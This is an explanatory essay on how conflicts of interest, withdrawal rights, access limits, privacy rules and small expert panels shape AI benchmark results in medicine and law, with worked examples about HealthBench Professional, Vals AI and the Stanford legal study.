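A law firm that plants errors in its own drafts to test its reviewers wants an accurate result, because it bears the consequences of any errors they miss. A company that tests a product it sells benefits from a high score, so although its figures may be right, readers need to know who chose the questions, who saw the answers and who could stop publication.

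| | HealthBench Professional | Vals AI's legal research test | The Stanford legal study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the questions | OpenAI, from physicians' conversations | Law firms | The researchers |
| Who sees the answers | OpenAI | Vals AI and its graders | The researchers |
| Who may publish | OpenAI, and anyone who reruns the test | Vals AI, unless the maker withdraws | The researchers |
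| Likely bias | Cases chosen around one company's models | Poor results disappear | Questions harder than everyday ones |

### When a developer chooses the hard cases

Physicians wrote the conversations and rubrics in HealthBench Professional, but OpenAI decided which ones to keep and tested its competitors' models as well as its own. The Decoder points out this conflict of interest and adds that OpenAI cites outside tests, such as Stanford's MedHELM, in which its models also rank at the top. Those rankings are evidence that the models are good, but not of how large a lead they should have on OpenAI's own test.

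About a third of the conversations come from physicians trying to make a model fail. If that model always came from the same company, scores are hard to compare. Suppose models A and B both answer 80% of ordinary questions well. Company A builds a test in which two-thirds of the questions are ordinary and one-third are questions model A got wrong, then trains a new model on similar failures.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Questions model A failed | Test score |
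|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% | 53% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| A's successor | 80% | 75% | 78% |

All three models are equally good on ordinary questions, but the test puts A 17 points behind B and A's successor 8 points ahead of B, even though nobody cheated. At launch, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.1 points on HealthBench Professional, and selection of this kind could easily create or hide a gap that small. Publishing separate scores for the ordinary conversations would help.

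An outside rerun of HealthBench Professional, reported in *InclusionMed*, does not settle whether OpenAI's models have an advantage on the company's own test. Among the paper's ten highest-ranked models, GPT-6 Astra scored best on HealthBench Professional in all six named clinical specialties, but it came fourth on the average of five tests. The gap could reflect that advantage, but three of the other tests require a model to complete tasks with software, and GPT-6 Astra may be better at conversation.

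### When a maker can withdraw its results

Vals AI tests a product only with its maker's explicit approval, and lets the maker withdraw before publication. In return, the makers give it access and technical help, but they do not receive the questions in advance. Vals AI discloses that at least one of the companies it tested is a customer.

These terms do more to protect the questions than to keep products in the test. LexisNexis withdrew from the first Vals AI report, citing the timing, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). Legal Tech Monitor reports that neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters opted into the later test of legal research, and that neither explained why. A third large company, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test was not designed for enterprise AI tools.

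Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) considers other possible motives for vLex's withdrawal. Products can change in the three months between a test and its publication, and a well-known brand has more to lose from even a narrow defeat. Nobody has published vLex's score, so its withdrawal is not evidence that it did badly.

The right to withdraw can still distort the results. Suppose five products score 80, 78, 76, 66 and 60. If the two weakest withdraw, the published average rises from 72 to 78. The lawyers in the Vals AI test scored 69, so every published score would be higher than theirs, even though two of the five products scored lower.

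Companies also choose which outside results to advertise. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* praises independent testing and cites a Vals AI study in which the company's CoCounsel outperformed rivals at tasks such as summarising documents. LexisNexis publicised the Stanford comparison that it won.

A maker that cooperates with a test still controls access to its system. Vals AI found a mistake in one question after the makers had closed their connections, so it could not collect new answers and had to drop the question.

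### Testing without the makers' help

Magesh and colleagues could publish without anyone's approval, and no company could remove a result, but they needed access to the products. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawSites that Thomson Reuters did not grant three requests for access to its Westlaw tool, and said that transparency was "sorely lacking in this space". Thomson Reuters replied that it provided access after it saw the paper in the days before publication. Both accounts can be true, because the researchers had already finished testing a different product by then.

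The lack of cooperation also limited what the study could measure. Only the companies know what their customers ask, so Magesh and colleagues had to put together their own mix of questions. They chose difficult ones, partly to test the companies' marketing claims. Academics have an interest in the result too, because a high error rate attracts more attention than a low one. The researchers also note that newer companies, such as Harvey, restricted access to their tools even more.

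The study may nevertheless have influenced the industry. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compares vendors' claims before and after the 2024 study, and reports that most companies have stopped saying their tools never hallucinate. Court cases about invented citations were also becoming common, so the study was probably not the only reason.

### What only developers can do

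Developers can see how people use their products. OpenAI, which says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, can check whether a fault is common or rare, while outsiders have to guess. It can also correct the model, and a correction to the free version would reach more people than any published warning.

Few universities could pay for OpenAI's 700,000 physician reviews. If each review took five minutes at $130 an hour, the rate Cecil and Freedman paid medical experts, the total would be about 58,000 hours and $7.6 million.

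OpenAI has also paid for a direct comparison of its models with physicians. Physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel compared these with the models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion, including accuracy. An outsider would struggle to afford such a comparison. But OpenAI chose the conversations used in it, and outsiders cannot check its claim that they are representative because the usage records are private.

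### Who can look up a case

Court opinions in the United States are in the public domain, but reading them can cost money. Liu and colleagues note that PACER, the federal courts' system, charges by the page and that commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 a query. If a free search finds 27 of the 30 cases in a brief, looking up the other three could cost as much as $300.

Free archives also omit information that a careful reader needs. CourtListener does not show whether a case is still good law, and many of its opinions lack page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. Thomson Reuters sells an AI research tool and owns Westlaw, one of the main databases for checking that tool's citations.

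People without a lawyer are at the greatest disadvantage, because they rarely have a subscription and account for most of the recorded US cases of invented citations. Liu and colleagues warn that if courts keep increasing penalties without improving access, these litigants may give up on AI while law firms continue to benefit from it.

In Canada, by contrast, the non-profit database CanLII offers judgments from every court for free, with nearly complete coverage since 2001. One Canadian tribunal wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Yet Canada recorded more decisions involving invented citations in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025, so free access doesn't ensure that people check.

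### Why researchers can't simply share patient records

The records medical researchers need are private. One way for a US hospital to share them under the privacy law HIPAA is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including every part of a date except the year. This can make it impossible to tell the order of events, which matters for questions like those Moll and colleagues asked about years of cancer treatment.

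Researchers therefore often use substitutes. Asgari and colleagues relied mainly on mock consultations, OpenAI had physicians write conversations, and *InclusionMed* adapted published hospital cases. Each substitute omits something. For example, an actor in a mock consultation may describe symptoms more clearly than a patient would, and journals tend to publish unusual cases.

Missing materials, as well as privacy, can prevent outsiders from repeating a medical benchmark. *InclusionMed* collected 388 candidate benchmarks and found that only 104 (27%) came with enough material to reproduce them directly. Some of the others may be sound, but outsiders can't check them directly.

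### Who the experts are

Published pay for medical reviewers ranges from $18 an hour (Agarwal and colleagues) to $130 an hour (Cecil and Freedman). Both teams recruited for particular studies, so these rates may not reflect what AI companies pay. In its account of its physician network, OpenAI gives neither pay nor hours, so it is hard to judge how much time reviewers have to look things up. Low pay probably narrows the choice of reviewers, since busy specialists have little reason to accept it.

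OpenAI's network has more than 260 physicians, covering 60 countries, 49 languages and 26 specialties. This is far broader than most research panels, but it has few or no physicians for many combinations of country and specialty. There are 1,560 such combinations (60 × 26), so if each physician represents one, 260 physicians can cover at most a sixth of them. The network may have only one psychiatrist from Kenya, or none.

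Of the 388 benchmarks in the *InclusionMed* collection, 88% included English, and most listed an institution in the United States or China first. The researchers could identify a country for 338 of the 1,034 tasks they finally used, and 318 of those (94%) were set in the United States. None of the five final tests was mainly about helping patients or the public.

Where reviewers have worked matters for detecting fabrication because the right answer can depend on the country. A recommended drug may be unavailable in another country, or a reply may cite a screening programme that exists only in the United States. A reviewer who has worked in only one country may not notice such errors.

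Scores also vary by specialty: on HealthBench Professional, the median score of the ten leading models was 60.6 in obstetrics and gynaecology but 49.4 in psychiatry. Models may know less about psychiatry, the psychiatric conversations may be harder, or their rubrics may be stricter. Finding out which explanations are right would require more psychiatrists.

### How a small panel's blind spots spread

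In October 2026, Bansal and colleagues warned that training can spread the blind spots of a few experts. Their method turns about 100 expert judgments into a rubric that then scores more than 600,000 rewritten search queries, so anything the experts overlook is left out of every score.

Their rubric weights keeping the user's meaning at 0.35, keeping names and other key details at 0.25, specificity at 0.25 and clean wording at 0.15. Suppose every expert on the panel works with American savers, and a British user asks about taking a pension at 55. The rewrite "pension withdrawal age 55" loses only half the marks for specificity, so it scores 0.875. The rewrite "401(k) withdrawal age 55" names an American retirement plan, but a panel that assumes every user is American would see no loss of meaning and give it 1.0. Training would then favour the rewrite that finds the wrong country's rules,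 and a model answering from those documents could give a confident, well-cited but false answer.

Comparing the rubric with more judgments from the same experts would not reveal the problem, because the experts would make the same assumption. Bansal and colleagues therefore say that agreement with their experts is not evidence of fairness across groups of users, and advise rechecking the rubric whenever the panel, the subject or the documents change.

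They warn of this in their ethics statement but did not measure the effect. They could measure it by training two models with rubrics from different panels and having a third group compare the results. The risk is plausible even without that experiment, especially for small panels. In Jafari and colleagues' study, which used a panel of three psychiatrists, one person's unusual standard strongly affected the scores.

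### Safeguards and their limits

Magesh and colleagues preregistered their questions, which kept them from choosing questions based on the results but did not ensure that the questions were typical of real use. Once test questions are public, a company can also correct its product's answers to them without improving the product in general.

Releasing the labels lets other people find mistakes. Cecil and Freedman could recheck the *MedExpert* labels only because the clinicians' verdicts were available. But labels are of limited use without the answers they describe. Cruz and Rey-Blanco wanted to score both their own system and ChatGPT for Clinicians with two different model judges, to see how much the scores depended on the system and how much on the judge. They could not, because OpenAI had not published its product's individual replies. Their own study is not ideal either, since they work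 for the company whose system they tested and offer the judges' detailed records only on request.

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them, but a company can in principle record any question a tester sends to its server, so a question is most secure the first time it is used. Secrecy also makes mistakes in the answer key harder to find. FutureHouse found the faulty chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public. A private test may also draw on public material. The hospital cases in *InclusionMed* come from a journal, so a model's training data may include some of them, along with their diagnoses.

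Outside replication is the strongest check on whether a developer ran a test correctly. *InclusionMed* reran HealthBench Professional, which required collecting 92,400 replies. It kept OpenAI's conversations and rubrics, so any bias in the selection of cases remains. It also tested models through direct connections rather than through OpenAI's finished product, so its results do not confirm OpenAI's reported score of 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians.

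None of these safeguards prevents a company from withdrawing a poor result. Vals AI could require companies to commit before they see their scores, and name any that later pull out. Fewer companies would probably take part, but readers could trust the comparison more.
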